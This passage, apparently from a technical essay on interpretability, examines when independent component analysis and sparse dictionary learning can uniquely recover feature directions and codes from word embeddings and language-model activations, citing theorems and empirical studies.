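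Some theorems require less than full independence. *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (Mesters and Zwiernik, 2022) replaces it with conditions on higher-order moments and cumulants. Its results cover some models in which the sources share a common variance, as they do with the shared switch, but no method can recover the directions if the strengths are Gaussian. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) proves identifiability for sufficiently general sources when the average of each source does not depend on the value of any other single source. That condition implies zero correlation, so "animal" and "dog", which are correlated, violate it. If the sources form groups that are independent of each other, but the sources within each group are dependent, an analyst can generally recover at most the space that each group spans.

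*Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) tests the independence assumption on 300-dimensional word embeddings, vectors that each represent one word. The paper runs FastICA, scales the outputs to unit variance, and computes E[Sᵢ²Sⱼ²] for pairs of them. Independence would make this value 1, and the shared switch would make it 10. It was 1.93 for a component with top words such as "dishes" and "sauce" paired with one for "beer" and "ale", and 2.32 for a component for DNA and proteins paired with one for acids. It was 0.99 for the "dishes" component paired with one for statesmen and philosophers.

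Components that remain dependent on each other tend to be similar in meaning. For each of 100 components, Oyama and colleagues took the component most strongly dependent on it and one from the least dependent 30%, and asked GPT-4o mini which was closer in meaning to the original. It chose the dependent one 69% of the time and the other 27%. If these embeddings were a linear mixture of independent non-Gaussian sources, a successful fit would have removed this dependence. The independent-source model is therefore probably false for these data, in which case Comon's theorem gives no guarantee about the axes.

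### The number of features, linearity and noise

Comon's theorem also assumes a dictionary with no more columns than rows. FastICA can return at most n directions in an n-dimensional space, so it cannot return an overcomplete dictionary. Independence can still be informative when there are more sources than dimensions, but using it requires other theorems and algorithms.

Linear mixing is just as important. Darmois showed in 1952 that independence fixes almost nothing when the mixing function can be any smooth, invertible function. Given any two variables x₁ and x₂, we can replace each value of x₂ with its percentile among the points that have the same x₁. The new variable is uniformly distributed whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁. We could also start by replacing x₁ with almost any other function of the data and repeat the construction, which gives endless pairs of "independent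 components" with no relation to the true sources. Recovering the true sources with ICA therefore depends on the linear representation hypothesis, and the fact that ICA produces components does not test that hypothesis.

Forré proves that Gaussian noise with any covariance leaves the dictionary and the sources' distributions identifiable if the dictionary's columns are linearly independent and the sources are "Gaussian-free", meaning that no independent Gaussian part can be split off from them. A feature that is exactly zero on a positive share of tokens meets this requirement, because an independent Gaussian part would spread out the spike at zero. In practice, noise still causes two problems. Ordinary FastICA whitens with a covariance that includes the noise, so the true directions are generally no longer perpendicular afterwards. Also, the exact code of a noisy vector can't be recovered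 even when the dictionary is known perfectly.

### Word embeddings

In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) found that many word vectors combine a few interpretable axes. The vector for "ferrari" is large on an axis for cars and another for Italian things, and the vector for "kurosawa" combines film with Japan. To measure the coherence of each axis, they added an intruder to its top five words and scored how far it was from the other five. ICA scored 1.57, compared with 1.26 for varimax, an older rotation method, and 1.13 for principal component analysis.

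Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, gave a similar test to people. They fitted 512 components to 512-dimensional embeddings and showed annotators four words from one extreme of a component, plus an intruder. Annotators found the intruder 42% of the time with ICA components and 31% with the original dimensions. Guessing would give 20%. The highest score achievable in practice was about 50%, because the test covered both ends of each component and most components have a meaning at only one end.

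These scores show that the non-Gaussian directions are easier to interpret than the alternatives, but a false feature such as "animals other than dogs" would also easily pass an intruder test.

Agreement between separately trained embeddings is more informative. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA on embeddings for seven languages, with 50,000 words each, and used translations only afterwards to match the axes. Many axes matched well, including those for first names, ships and the sea, and meals. Axes from principal component analysis matched poorly, so fitting perpendicular axes to similar data was not enough to produce the agreement. ICA axes also matched across word embeddings, the language model BERT and several image models.

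In a translation test, translation using matched ICA axes was correct 43% of the time on one set of embeddings and 19% on another, compared with 2% and 1% for principal component analysis. Applying a random linear transformation to each language's embeddings barely changed the ICA results. But they would be stable even if the independent-source model were false, because whitening reduces any invertible linear transformation to at most a rotation, and ICA searches over all rotations.

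Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, used the same type of embeddings to test whether repeated runs in one language agree. They ran ICA ten times per language, grouped the resulting components into 300 clusters and gave each cluster a quality score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means that the components in a cluster closely resemble each other and differ from those outside it. Only 118 English clusters, 104 Chinese and 64 Japanese scored above 0.8. Starting from the most reliable components, they used a statistical test to identify 47 groups that spanned at least two languages, 26 of which included all three.

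Some of the 300 axes are reproducible, but most are much less so. If the ICA model held exactly, unlimited data and a successful search would return every axis on every run. The unstable axes could come from nearly Gaussian components, dependent groups with no preferred rotation, or searches that stopped at different peaks. A high quality score rules out most of these problems for an individual axis, but it does not show that the axis is a true feature. For example, if "animal" and "dog" were related in the same way in every language, ICA could produce the same error in all of them.

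The number of components can also affect what ICA finds. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, ran ICA on text embeddings from 25 models and looked for components that separate paired texts, such as sentences and their translations. Preliminary fits with many components either failed to converge or produced no standout component, whereas 32 or 64 components gave the clearest signal. Myntti and colleagues attribute this to their small, homogeneous datasets.

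### Hidden states of large language models

Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*, applied ICA to activations from Llama 3 8B and 70B. They sampled text from the model to build a vocabulary of 250,000 words, put each word into a prompt about its meaning, and recorded the layer 8 activation vector for the last token. They reduced the vectors to 512 or 1,024 dimensions with principal component analysis, then ran FastICA. They used a threshold to turn each component into a yes-or-no feature and had GPT-4o name it.

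In the 70B model, more than 20 of the 512 components corresponded to particular languages, more than 15 to kinds of places and more than 40 to programming. The maps of related components around "music" looked similar in both models, but this comparison only illustrates the similarity and doesn't measure it. The design also limits how far the result generalizes to other activations, because all the vectors came from one prompt template and reducing 8,192 dimensions to 512 discards any feature that contributes little variance.

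Earlier results on ordinary text were less favourable to ICA. Cunningham and colleagues used ICA as a baseline for their SAEs on Pythia, and the SAE features had higher interpretability scores. This may be because an ICA component is active to some degree on nearly every token, whereas an SAE feature is usually off. But limiting ICA to as many active components per token as the SAE closed only a small part of the gap.

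In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) argue that poor fitting had held ICA back. They collected a million activation vectors per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. On GPT-2's raw vectors, FastICA met the usual convergence test in only 2 of 12 layers. Scaling every vector to length one raised this to 8, and accepting a layer once 95% of its components had converged raised it to 10. For layers that still failed, they halved the number of components until the fit converged.

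The rescaling weakens the theoretical argument because it makes even perfectly independent sources dependent. If x = Dz, dividing x by its length divides every coefficient by the same number, which depends on all the sources. Convergence shows only that one run stopped changing, so it doesn't establish that a run from another starting point would reach the same directions.

The resulting components were not arbitrary. Excess kurtosis was near zero for random directions, higher for SAE feature directions, and highest for ICA directions. Liu and Han labelled 150 randomly chosen components that had converged. They found a usable description for 142 and were highly confident in 127. A second expert tested those 127 labels with new prompts, some written to activate the component and others to leave it inactive, and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. For example, one GPT-2 component responded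 strongly to "after" but hardly at all to "when" in the same position.

Components with higher kurtosis tended to depend on less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 across the three models. A search for extreme kurtosis will therefore tend to favour features tied to single words or short phrases over features that track a topic.

If a layer had no more features than dimensions, and those features were sparse and independent, a successful SAE and a successful ICA fit should find the same directions. Liu and Han compared each ICA component with its closest match in a public SAE. Among the components they had sampled for labelling, the median cosine similarity was between 0.42 and 0.44 in each model, with a low of about 0.1 and a high of about 0.7. A random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions has a best match of about 0.15 among 30,000 random directions. The two methods therefore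 pick up some of the same structure, but at least one of them is not recovering the full set of true directions. If a layer of GPT-2 has more than 768 features, ICA must miss some of them, because it finds at most 768 components.

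## Can independence still work with more features than dimensions?

FastICA can find at most n directions because it keeps its outputs perpendicular, not because it assumes the sources are independent. If the sources are independent and none of them is Gaussian, the distribution of activation vectors can determine far more feature directions than the space has dimensions.

### No limit on the number of directions

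Let x = Dz as before, where D has m columns in n dimensions and m can be as large as we like. Eriksson and Koivunen (2004), in *Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models*, proved that independent non-Gaussian sources make D identifiable if and only if no two of its columns are collinear, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other. Even a thousand columns in two dimensions would be identifiable if no two were collinear. *Identifiability in Unlinked Linear Regression* (2025) notes that this condition is much weaker than requiring all the columns to be linearly independent, which is impossible when m exceeds n.

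Collinear columns cause trouble because one source can do the work of two. If d₂ = cd₁, then

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = (z₁ + cz₂)d₁

Some of the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained stored two features in exactly opposite directions. ICA would merge such a pair into a single source, positive for one feature and negative for the other.

If no columns are collinear, the data determine even the number of features. Forré proves that two dictionaries that meet the conditions and imply the same distribution must have the same number of columns. With an SAE, the analyst has to choose this number, m, before training.

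Since whitening no longer helps, Forré's proof works with the logarithms of characteristic functions. Write ψⱼ for the one that belongs to source j. Because the sources are independent, the logarithm for x is a sum (near u = 0):

log φ(u) = ψ₁(d₁ᵀu) + … + ψₘ(dₘᵀu)

Suppose that a second dictionary gives the same distribution but has no column collinear with d₁. Its sum must equal the first dictionary's sum for every small u. For any other column b from either dictionary, there is a small step h that is perpendicular to b but not to d₁, because b and d₁ are not collinear. Moving from u to u + h leaves bᵀu unchanged, so subtracting the original equation from the shifted one removes the term for b. Doing this for every other column leaves only a repeated difference of ψ₁, which equals zero. A continuous function with this property is a polynomial. By Marcinkiewicz's 1939 theorem, ψ₁ can be a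 polynomial only if the source is Gaussian or constant. A direction missing from the second dictionary must therefore belong to a Gaussian source.

Independence therefore distinguishes between two sets of directions that sparsity could not tell apart. Every point in the plane has an exact 2-sparse code using either the three colour directions or the same three turned by 30 degrees. But if the strengths of red, green and blue are independent and non-Gaussian, only one of these sets can produce the distribution of the points from independent sources.

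### How the fourth cumulant reveals the columns

The theorem doesn't give a procedure for finding D. Many methods use the fourth cumulant, which appeared earlier as a number for one direction at a time. The full version is a tensor, an array with one entry for every choice of four coordinates p, q, r and s. For data with mean zero, the entry is

E[x_p x_q x_r x_s] − E[x_p x_q]E[x_r x_s] − E[x_p x_r]E[x_q x_s] − E[x_p x_s]E[x_q x_r]

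When the sources are independent, the tensor is a sum with one term per feature:

κ₄ = λ₁ d₁⊗d₁⊗d₁⊗d₁ + … + λₘ dₘ⊗dₘ⊗dₘ⊗dₘ

Here λⱼ is the fourth cumulant of source j, and the entries of d⊗d⊗d⊗d are products of four entries of d. The covariance is a similar sum of the matrices dⱼdⱼᵀ, but rotating the dictionary gives a different sum with the same total. The decomposition into fourth powers is usually unique if there are not too many terms.

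One way to find it has three steps:

1. Rearrange the tensor as a matrix, with a row for every pair (p, q) and a column for every pair (r, s).
2. Compute the space that its columns span. If every λⱼ is nonzero and the matrices dⱼdⱼᵀ are linearly independent, this is the space that those matrices span.
3. Search this space for matrices of rank one. If the only ones are multiples of the dⱼdⱼᵀ, each gives one feature direction, up to scaling.

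*Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) also recovers the matrices dⱼdⱼᵀ rather than the columns. These matrices must be linearly independent, which limits m to n(n + 1)/2, or 295,296 in 768 dimensions.

The fourth cumulant can miss directions that the full distribution determines. Suppose that the three colour strengths have the same symmetric, non-Gaussian distribution. Along a unit vector at angle θ, the fourth cumulant is then proportional to

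cos⁴θ + cos⁴(θ − 120°) + cos⁴(θ − 240°) = 9/8

It is the same for every rotation θ of the triangle. The directions are still identifiable, but finding them requires the sixth cumulant or a higher one.

Dependent features can produce the same tensor. The two sources with a shared switch had an excess kurtosis of 27 in every direction, so their fourth cumulant doesn't vary with direction either. An algorithm that assumes three independent sources could fit this tensor perfectly with any three equally spaced directions, even though the data contain only two features, at right angles. A perfect fit to the tensor is therefore no evidence that the sources are independent.

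### What it costs to estimate

Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, studied the equally spaced case with more sources. They placed ten directions 18 degrees apart in a plane and assumed that the analyst knows everything except the rotation of the whole arrangement. The data have an excess kurtosis of 0.6 along every direction, so they are visibly non-Gaussian, but no direction stands out. Finding the rotation to within 4.5 degrees, with a 75% chance of success whatever its true value, takes at least about 60.3 million observations. This number grows exponentially with the number of sources, and in the long run each extra source multiplies it by at least 4.6 on average.

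Such crowding is mostly a problem in low dimensions. *The More, the Merrier* (2013) shows that ICA can require exponentially large samples when the dimension is low. For high dimensions, it points to an algorithm that handles Gaussian noise and more sources than dimensions, with a sample size and running time that grow only polynomially.

The tensor's size is itself a problem in hundreds of dimensions. For 768 dimensions, the tensor has about 348 billion entries, of which 14.6 billion are distinct, while the covariance matrix has only 295,296 distinct entries. As with kurtosis, a few extreme vectors can dominate the estimate of each entry.

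Maximising kurtosis directly, as FastICA does, avoids storing the tensor but doesn't remove the sampling error. For ICA with as many sources as dimensions, *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis* (Auddy and Yuan, 2023) proves that maximising the sample kurtosis fails if the number of vectors is well below n², which is about 590,000 for n = 768. In principle, a number proportional to n is enough, but the estimator that achieves this takes too long to compute. The paper also proves that a large class of fast algorithms needs about n² vectors, up to a logarithmic factor.

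Rare features probably make matters worse. Auddy and Yuan assume that every source's excess kurtosis stays below a fixed bound. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand, with Gaussian strengths, has an excess kurtosis of almost 3,000. A sample of 590,000 vectors would contain only about 590 examples of it.

### One Gaussian source

All cumulants of a Gaussian variable above the second are zero. A Gaussian source therefore contributes nothing to κ₄, and its direction affects only the covariance. Two Gaussian sources make the dictionary unidentifiable for any number of columns, as in Comon's theorem. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) settled the remaining case of exactly one Gaussian source.

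Their condition concerns the same space of matrices as the three-step method. When no two columns of D are collinear, D is identifiable for every choice of sources with at most one Gaussian if and only if no weighted sum of d₁d₁ᵀ, …, dₘdₘᵀ equals bbᵀ for a vector b that isn't collinear with any column. If such a b exists, then for some choices of sources an analyst can replace the Gaussian source's direction with b and adjust the other sources to make up the difference in covariance.

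Wang and Seigal give an example with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the third source is Gaussian. For b = (1, 2),

bbᵀ = −d₁d₁ᵀ + 2d₂d₂ᵀ + 2d₃d₃ᵀ

so the condition fails. To see the consequence, let s₁ and s₂ be exponential variables and r₁ and r₂ standard Gaussian ones, all independent, and let

x₁ = s₁ + r₁ + r₂ and x₂ = s₂ + 2r₂

Two dictionaries explain these data:

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
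|---|---|---|
| Source along (1, 0) | s₁ | s₁ + r₁ |
| Source along (0, 1) | s₂ − r₁ + r₂ | s₂ |
| Gaussian source | r₁ + r₂, along (1, 1) | r₂, along (1, 2) |

The three sources are independent in both explanations. They are independent in the first because r₁ + r₂ and r₂ − r₁ are uncorrelated Gaussian variables. Both explanations reproduce every vector exactly, but they give the Gaussian source different directions. This is possible because the non-Gaussian sources can contain some Gaussian variation.

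The condition fails whenever three columns lie in one plane, however many dimensions the space has, because their three matrices span all the symmetric matrices on that plane. All five directions in the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found lie in one plane, so the condition fails there. If one of those five features were Gaussian and the others contained Gaussian parts, the data might not determine the Gaussian feature's direction.

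Columns drawn at random almost never line up like this. Wang and Seigal proved that almost every dictionary meets their condition if m is at most n(n − 1)/2. The same is true of two columns in two dimensions and four columns in three, which are each one above that limit. In 768 dimensions, the limit is 294,528, and almost every dictionary with more columns fails the condition.

This limit applies only when one of the sources is Gaussian. Without a Gaussian source, 768 dimensions could hold a million identifiable directions. The SAEs described earlier were also well below the limit, with a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of directions.

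To find the columns, Wang and Seigal first decompose κ₄, which gives all the non-Gaussian directions. They then add the covariance matrix to the space spanned by the matrices dⱼdⱼᵀ and search the enlarged space for one new rank-one matrix, which gives the Gaussian direction. To test this, they split 800,000 patches of photographs, each 7 × 7 pixels, into two halves and fitted 114 directions in 49 dimensions to each half. The two sets of directions looked alike, and the two Gaussian directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99. This is good evidence that the method is stable, but it doesn't test whether photographs are mixtures of independent sources.

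### Dense Gaussian noise

Real activation vectors probably also contain variation that no sparse feature explains. Suppose that

x = Dz + e

where e is Gaussian noise that is independent of z and spread over all n dimensions, with any covariance. This is like adding up to n Gaussian sources, so the noise's own directions are unidentifiable.

Forré uses the proof by repeated differences to show that feature directions with non-Gaussian sources stay unique, and so does their number, even if there are more of them than dimensions. The proof checks one direction at a time, and only a direction with a Gaussian source can be missing from a rival dictionary. In the example with two explanations, both contain (1, 0) and (0, 1) and differ only in the Gaussian source. The tensor leads to the same conclusion because Gaussian noise adds nothing to κ₄, though it makes estimates of κ₄ from a finite sample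 less accurate.

The boundary between feature and noise can still be ambiguous. Forré's example is a source that is always 1 or −1, observed with Gaussian noise. The same data could come from a noiseless source whose distribution has two Gaussian humps. Both explanations give the source the same direction but different values.

The result also requires the noise to be exactly Gaussian and independent of the codes. It would not apply if, for example, the noise were larger on tokens with many active features. Real features can also look like noise, because a large group of weak features that are active on most tokens would have a nearly Gaussian sum. Their directions are identifiable in theory, but an analyst with a realistic sample might be unable to distinguish these features from noise.

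### Why a known dictionary does not give the codes

Suppose the analyst knows D exactly and there is no noise. If D is square and invertible, the code is D⁻¹x. A dictionary with more columns than rows has no left inverse, meaning no matrix W satisfies WDz = z for every code z. With 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, the codes that produce a given vector form a space of at least 3,328 dimensions. Wang and Seigal note that when there are more sources than dimensions, an analyst may recover the dictionary but not the sources.

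Eriksson and Koivunen give separate conditions for recovering the dictionary, the values of the sources and the distributions of the sources. With an overcomplete dictionary, the data may not determine even the distributions. Take the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Adding independent Gaussian parts with variance 2 to the first two sources changes the distribution of x in the same way as adding parts with variance 1 to the last two, since both add 2 to the variance of each coordinate and nothing to their covariance. The data determine the four directions but not which sources contain the Gaussian parts.

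If the analyst also knows the distributions, independence gives the probability of each possible code. Return to the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let each source be 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. No source is Gaussian, so the dictionary is identifiable. The vector (1, 1) can come from two codes:

- (0, 0, 1), with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081
- (1, 1, 0), with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009

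The sparser code is nine times as likely, and the vector contains no further information about which code produced it. An analyst who always chooses the sparser code will be wrong for about one in ten of these vectors.

To be certain, the analyst would need to know that no more than one feature is ever active at a time. But then the sources would not be independent, because one active feature would rule out the other two. The same conflict arises for any strict limit k below m, because m independent sources that are each sometimes active will occasionally all be active together.

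## When does sparsity alone make the dictionary unique?

A strict limit on the number of active features rules out independence, but it can replace independence as the assumption that makes the dictionary unique. If every code has at most k nonzero entries, each activation vector lies in one of many k-dimensional subspaces, one for each possible support. The uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries rely on this geometry. They don't assume independence or a particular distribution shape, so they can still apply when feature strengths are Gaussian.

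### Unique codes for a known dictionary

Suppose first that the analyst already has D. The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. The term comes from *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003). The three colour directions have a spark of 3, because any two are linearly independent but all three sum to zero.

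The spark condition requires that no two different k-sparse codes give the same vector. This holds exactly when the spark is larger than 2k, so that any 2k columns are linearly independent (or all of them, if there are fewer than 2k). The proof has two halves:

- If Dz = Dz′ for two different k-sparse codes, then D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so some set of at most 2k columns is dependent.
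- If some set of at most 2k columns is dependent, a weighted sum of them equals zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two different k-sparse codes for the same vector.

The colours have a spark of 3, which fails the condition for k = 2, so their 2-sparse codes had to be nonnegative to be unique.

An n-dimensional space contains at most n independent vectors, so an overcomplete dictionary can meet the condition only if 2k is at most n. Most dictionaries reach this limit. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) notes that a random Gaussian matrix has a spark of n + 1 with probability one. With 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, every code with up to 384 nonzero entries is therefore unique.

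Checking a particular dictionary is much harder. For k = 40, a direct check would have to test about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 columns. Bruckstein and colleagues note that computing the spark is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code, which is intractable in general.

### Coherence and restricted isometry

Coherence is a cheaper substitute, because it compares the columns only in pairs. Scale every column to length one and let μ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between two of them. For any p columns, the matrix of their inner products has ones on the diagonal and entries of at most μ in size elsewhere. If (p − 1)μ is less than 1, each diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its row, which makes the matrix invertible and the columns independent. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and k-sparse codes are unique whenever

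k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

This test is safe but very pessimistic, since it allows for the worst case in which all the small overlaps add up. Bruckstein and colleagues quote a lower limit on the coherence of any dictionary,

μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1)))

For 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, coherence is at least about 0.033, so it cannot guarantee that codes with more than 15 nonzero entries are unique. Random directions would have a coherence of around 0.19, which guarantees uniqueness only up to three nonzero entries. The SAEs described earlier used 40, so coherence could not have shown whether their codes were unique.

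The same bound guarantees that two practical methods will find the sparsest code. One adds columns greedily, and the other minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients. Both can also recover codes with far more nonzero entries than the bound covers. Bruckstein and colleagues tested them on 200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The coherence was 0.424, so the bound guaranteed success only for codes with a single nonzero entry, but both methods recovered codes with up to 26 nonzero entries.

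Exact uniqueness can also be fragile. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) are linearly independent, but an error of 0.01 in the data is enough to turn one into the other. Coherence gives some protection against this. Suppose that a code z with k nonzero entries reproduces x to within an error ε, and that k satisfies the coherence bound. Then the sparsest code that does so lies within

2ε / √(1 − μ(2k − 1))

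of z. For ten nonzero entries and the lowest possible coherence in the SAE example, that is about 3.2ε.

The restricted isometry property considers larger groups of columns at once. It holds at level s with constant δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖ ≤ ‖Dz‖ ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖

for every s-sparse z, so that D nearly preserves the length of sparse codes. Take s = 2k, and suppose that two k-sparse codes both reproduce x to within ε. Their images under D are at most 2ε apart, so the codes themselves are at most 2ε/(1 − δ) apart. Any δ below 1 implies the spark condition, and a small δ also limits the damage from noise. Candès and Tao proved that δ = 0.41 is enough for minimising the sum of absolute coefficients to find every k-sparse code exactly.

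Random dictionaries have the restricted isometry property with high probability if n is at least a constant times k log(m/k), whereas guarantees based on coherence require n to grow with the square of k. But the restricted isometry property, like the spark, is hard to verify for a given dictionary because it concerns every group of s columns.

### Finding an unknown dictionary

Now suppose the analyst doesn't know D. A simple case has three linearly independent directions in three dimensions and 2-sparse codes. The data lie on three planes through the origin, which meet like two walls and a floor in a corner. Each pair of planes shares one line, and these three lines are the feature directions. An analyst who can identify the planes can therefore find the dictionary. The colour example had no such structure, because any two colour directions span the whole plane.

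Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, extended this idea to overcomplete dictionaries. Their theorem assumes that D satisfies the spark condition and that every code has exactly k nonzero entries. Let T be the number of possible supports, that is, the number of ways to choose k features from m. The data must then meet two further conditions:

- Each of the T supports occurs in at least k + 1 vectors, and any k + 1 vectors with the same support span k dimensions.
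- Any k + 1 vectors that do not all have the same support span k + 1 dimensions.

Under these conditions, k + 1 vectors fit into a k-dimensional subspace only if they share a support. An analyst with unlimited computing time could therefore find every subspace by testing every group of k + 1 vectors.

An example in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) shows that the second condition is essential. It uses two different dictionaries, each with three directions in three dimensions. With 2-sparse codes, each dictionary gives three planes, and the planes of one cross those of the other in nine lines. The example places one data vector on each line. Every plane of either dictionary then contains exactly three vectors, so both dictionaries explain all nine vectors with 2-sparse codes. This disproved a 2005 theorem by Georgiev and colleagues that required only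 enough vectors on each subspace. Vectors with randomly drawn strengths would almost never be arranged this way.

Cohen and Gillis also object that the second condition comes close to assuming uniqueness. Aharon and colleagues further require any competing dictionary to satisfy the spark condition and its codes to be equally diverse. The theorem therefore leaves open whether an explanation that fails either requirement could fit the data, and a learning algorithm might well return one.

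### Hillar and Sommer's theorem

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed these demands. They proved that for any m and k, with k less than m, there is a set of kT² codes that is enough to identify every dictionary D satisfying the spark condition. If a matrix B with m columns can exactly reproduce the vectors that D produces from these codes, using k-sparse codes of its own, then B has the same columns as D, up to order and scaling, and its codes match the true ones in the same way. The theorem does not assume that B satisfies the spark condition, because the proof shows that it does.

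So any method that reproduces such data exactly with k-sparse codes and m columns has found the right answer. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a method will achieve such a fit.

The case k = 1 has a short proof. Only m vectors are needed, one for each feature at strength one, which are simply the columns d₁, …, dₘ. Suppose that B reproduces them with 1-sparse codes. Each column of D is then a multiple of a single column of B:

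dᵢ = cᵢ b_π(i)

where π(i) is the number of the column that B uses for vector i. The proof has four steps:

1. No cᵢ is zero. Otherwise dᵢ would be the zero vector, and the codes "feature i at strength one" and "nothing active" would give the same result, which the spark condition forbids.
2. No two features use the same column of B. If π(i) = π(j), then dᵢ = (cᵢ/cⱼ)dⱼ, so two different 1-sparse codes would give the same vector.
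3. B has m columns and the m features all use different ones, so π is a reordering. In matrix form, D = BPS, where P reorders the columns and S is a diagonal matrix containing the cᵢ.
4. The codes must match as well. If Dz = By for 1-sparse codes z and y, then Dz = D(S⁻¹P⁻¹y). Both z and S⁻¹P⁻¹y are 1-sparse, so the spark condition makes them equal.

The last step works for any k, so in general it is enough to prove that the dictionaries match.

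### From subspaces to single columns

When k is larger than one, a single vector no longer points along a feature direction, so Hillar and Sommer first match whole subspaces, then use those matches to match the individual columns.

The construction begins with kT vectors for each support, with strengths chosen so that any k of these vectors are linearly independent. One way is to give each vector the strengths α, α², …, αᵏ, using a different nonzero α for each vector.

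Next, consider the kT vectors that belong to one true support. B assigns each of them one of only T possible supports, so by the pigeonhole principle at least k of them must be assigned the same one. Those k vectors are independent, so they span the whole k-dimensional subspace of the true support. They also lie in the subspace of the support that B assigned, which has at most k dimensions, so the two subspaces must be identical.

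Repeating this for every support pairs each subspace of D with a subspace of B. The spark condition makes any k + 1 columns of D independent, so different supports of D span different subspaces and cannot be paired with the same subspace of B. Since both dictionaries have T supports, every subspace of B is paired with exactly one subspace of D.

The final stage intersects subspaces. Any vector in the subspaces of two true supports has a k-sparse code on each. By the spark condition these codes are the same, so the code uses only features in both supports. If two supports of B share k − 1 columns, their subspaces overlap in at least k − 1 dimensions. These are also the subspaces of two supports of D, which must therefore share k − 1 features. The shared columns of B span the same space as those features. This pairs sets of k − 1 columns of B with sets of k − 1 columns of D, and repeating the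 argument pairs sets of k − 2 columns, and so on down to single columns. Each column of D is then a multiple of a column of B, and the argument for k = 1 completes the proof.

In the three-dimensional example, the process takes one step. B must have the same three planes as D, and a column of B that belongs to two supports must lie on the line where two of those planes meet.

The codes can be right even if the dictionary looks meaningless. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which a random matrix compressed 16 × 16 pixel patches of photographs to half as many numbers. The dictionary learned from the compressed patches looked like noise, but correlating its codes with the original patches revealed the edge-like patterns that sparse coding usually finds in photographs. Someone who judged the dictionary by whether its columns looked interpretable would have missed these patterns.

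### How many vectors the theorems ask for

With 16 features and three active at a time, there are 560 possible supports. The fixed set of codes then contains

3 × 560² = 940,800

vectors. It is this large because the same codes have to work for every dictionary that satisfies the spark condition.

Random strengths sharply reduce the number of vectors needed. Hillar and Sommer proved that, for any given dictionary that satisfies the condition, k + 1 randomly drawn vectors per support are enough with probability one. That makes 4 × 560 = 2,240 vectors in the example. The extra vector makes a shared support detectable. Any k vectors fit into some k-dimensional subspace, whether or not they share a support, but another random vector would almost never fall into the same subspace by chance.

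This count assumes exactly four vectors for each support. If the supports were drawn at random with equal probability, an analyst would need about 9,000 vectors to have a 95% chance of seeing every support at least four times.

With 4,096 features and k = 40 active at a time, there are roughly 10⁹⁶ possible supports. Even k + 1 activation vectors per support would require about 10⁹⁸ vectors in total, so no dataset could meet the condition. Theorems with realistic sample sizes need assumptions about how the codes are randomly generated.

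These counts are sufficient, but far fewer vectors may be enough. In the three-plane example, nine vectors are enough if four lie on one plane, three on another and two on the third, as long as no vector lies on two of the planes and no two vectors are parallel. Any other plane crosses the first in a single line, so it contains at most one of the first plane's four vectors. Three such planes would miss at least one of the four, so every valid dictionary must include the first plane. If neither of the other two planes were the second plane, they would cover at most two of its three vectors, so the dictionary must include the second plane too. The last two vectors then determine the third plane.

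Cohen and Gillis generalise this argument to dictionaries with no more columns than dimensions. If every code has a fixed proportion of zeros, such as 10%, the number of vectors needs to grow only in proportion to the number of features, provided the vectors are well spread over the subspaces. They leave overcomplete dictionaries to future work.

### Noise and dictionaries of the wrong size

Real data never fit exactly, but Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) proved in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that the solution is also stable. If B and its k-sparse codes reproduce every vector to within a small error ε, then, after reordering and rescaling, each column of B lies within a constant times ε of the true column, and the error in the codes shrinks to zero with ε. The constant depends on the dictionary, the supports and the strengths.

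The guarantee holds only while ε stays below a threshold. Suppose that each data vector is a single feature at strength one, and that all the features are perpendicular. A competing dictionary could replace the first two features with their average, ½(d₁ + d₂), and reconstruct each with an error of about 0.71. An analyst who accepts errors that large cannot tell that there are two features.

Garfinkle and Hillar give a formula for the constant, but computing it can take exponential time, so an analyst usually can't use it to put error bars on a learned dictionary. They illustrate stability with data vectors that each combine eight of 64 wave patterns. FastICA recovered the patterns gradually less precisely as the noise increased.

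They also allow B to have more columns than D. The number of columns must have some limit, because a dictionary with one column for every data vector fits everything with 1-sparse codes. B can't have fewer than m columns if ε is below the threshold. So for exact data, the right number of features is the smallest that allows a perfect fit.

If B has m′ columns, where m′ is larger than m, the theorem guarantees that at least

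m − (r − 1)(m′ − m)

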